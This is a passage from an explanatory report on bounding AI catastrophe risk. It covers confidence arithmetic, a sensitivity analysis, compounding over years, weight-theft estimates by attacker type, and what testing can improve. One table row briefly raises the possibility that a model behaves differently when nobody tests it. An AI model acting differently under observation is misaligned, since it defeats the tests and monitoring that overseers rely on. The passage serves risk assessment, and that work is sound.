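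A developer can bound a quantity it can test with 99.44% confidence, but doing so takes many tests. If the biological figure rested only on independent tests of a single expected attempt, a bound of 0.20% would take 1,497 clean tests at 95% confidence and 2,594 at 99.44%. For a judgement, 99.44% confidence means being wrong no more than once in 180 such claims. This requires estimating the extreme tails of probability distributions, which Bishop and colleagues note that experts do very poorly.

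Suppose the developer achieves it anyway. With 95% confidence in 1.20% and no further assumptions, Bishop's formula gives

1.20% + 5% − (1.20% × 5%) = 6.14%.

The 5% doubt contributes about four times as much to the total as the bound does. Nine ordinary 95% bounds guarantee only 55% confidence that all nine hold. At that confidence, the formula would give about 46%, which is useless as a safety claim. If the developer had separate evidence that the chance of catastrophe would be at most 10% even if the 1.20% were wrong, the result would be 1.64%.

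The 6.14% applies to one year. Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing such a figure to calculate the chance of surviving a series of demands, and the same problem arises with a series of years. Suppose the true yearly risk stays the same for ten years. Compounding 6.14% would give a 47% chance of at least one catastrophe, but this counts the same doubt ten times, because if the 1.20% is wrong in one year, it is wrong in all ten. In the worst case consistent with the developer's beliefs, the ten-year risk is about 16%.

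### Changing the inputs

| Change | Total with this change alone | Total with all changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Double the chance of theft, to 2% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Double the remainder, to 0.40% | 1.40% | 1.50% |
| Drop the credit for overlap | 1.25% | 1.55% |

All three changes together raise the total only from 6.14% to 6.47%. Halving the doubt from 5% to 2.5% would have a much larger effect, lowering the total to 3.67%.

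Doubling is a mild test for inputs that nobody has measured, though. It may be more useful to ask how wrong each input would have to be to change a decision. If the developer had promised to keep the total below 2%, the chance of theft would have to be 9%, nine times the assumed figure, to break that promise. Alternatively, the remainder would have to be 1.00%, five times the assumed figure. Smaller errors are enough when they affect factors that multiply each other. Tripling both the chance of theft and the chance of catastrophe after it would also bring the total to 2%, because their product would rise from 0.10% to 0.90%.

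The overlap credit is hardly worth including. It lowers the total by only 0.05 percentage points and adds a ninth quantity that could be wrong. Without it, eight bounds, each held with 95% confidence, give at least 60% confidence in a total of 1.25%. Including it gives at least 55% confidence in a total of 1.20%.

### What tests could improve

| Quantity | Evidence that could improve it | What remains a judgement |
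|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse without theft | Attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards | How many people will try, and how hard |
| Cyber misuse | The same tests, and records of real attacks | How AI changes attackers' choices |
| Misaligned action | Tests of behaviour, and monitoring in use | Whether the model behaves the same way when nobody tests it |
| Automated research | Measurements of how much research the system speeds up | Whether faster research leads to catastrophe |
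| Theft | Simulated break-ins | What the most capable states could do |
| Catastrophe after theft | Tests of the model without safeguards | What the thieves would want |
| Combined lesser harms | Studies of shared causes and emergency services | How often rare events coincide |
| Remainder | New pathways found by outside reviewers | Almost all of it |
| Overlap | Incidents that fit both descriptions | The minimum chance of a catastrophe of this kind |

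Biological misuse is among the easier quantities to test, but estimating it still depends heavily on judgement. In the model that Clymer and his co-authors propose, red-team tests measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts then estimate how many attempts people will make each year, how much time they will spend, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. The researchers call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

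The number of attempts may also change once the system is available. Srivastava points out that this number depends on the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version and level of effort the developer tested. If 0.20% were the bound for a single attempt and three people tried, the biological term would rise by 0.40 percentage points and the total would reach 1.60%. This increase is larger than that from all three changes in the sensitivity table combined.

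The public record is of little help in estimating the probability of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But Srivastava calculates that a bound of 1% at 95% confidence needs 299 trials without a failure. If each trial is one developer's weights going unstolen for one year, that means 299 developer-years, and any theft would have to be noticed and made public. With 29 developer-years without a theft, the bound would be 10% and the total would be 2.10%. Some published forecasts of theft therefore rely partly on opinion. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress, draws on anonymous polls of security professionals and describes many of its predictions as highly uncertain.

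A security team can make its estimate more testable by dividing it by attacker. The RAND researchers use a scale that matches five levels of protection for weights to five levels of attacker. A level is not a probability, but it tells the team which attackers to imitate in a simulated break-in. In this invented division, the chance of theft is still 1%:

| Attacker | Chance of theft | Biological catastrophe after theft | Product |
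|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable states | 0.8% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Everyone else | 0.2% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Total | 1.0% | | 0.10% |

Attackers other than states account for most of the risk, even though states account for most of the thefts. A hired team can also imitate these other attackers more realistically than it can imitate states. Separating the two groups replaces two bounded quantities with four, which brings the number of bounds to eleven. With each bound at 95%, the guaranteed confidence falls from 55% to 45%.

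The remainder is the hardest to improve. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that this is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. If outside reviewers find no new pathway, the developer has some reason to keep the 0.20%, but no calculation that supports it at 99.44% confidence.

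More tests elsewhere can't make up for this. Even if the developer removed all doubt about biological misuse, cyber misuse and theft, leaving the whole 5% for the other six quantities, each of those six would still need about 99.17% confidence.
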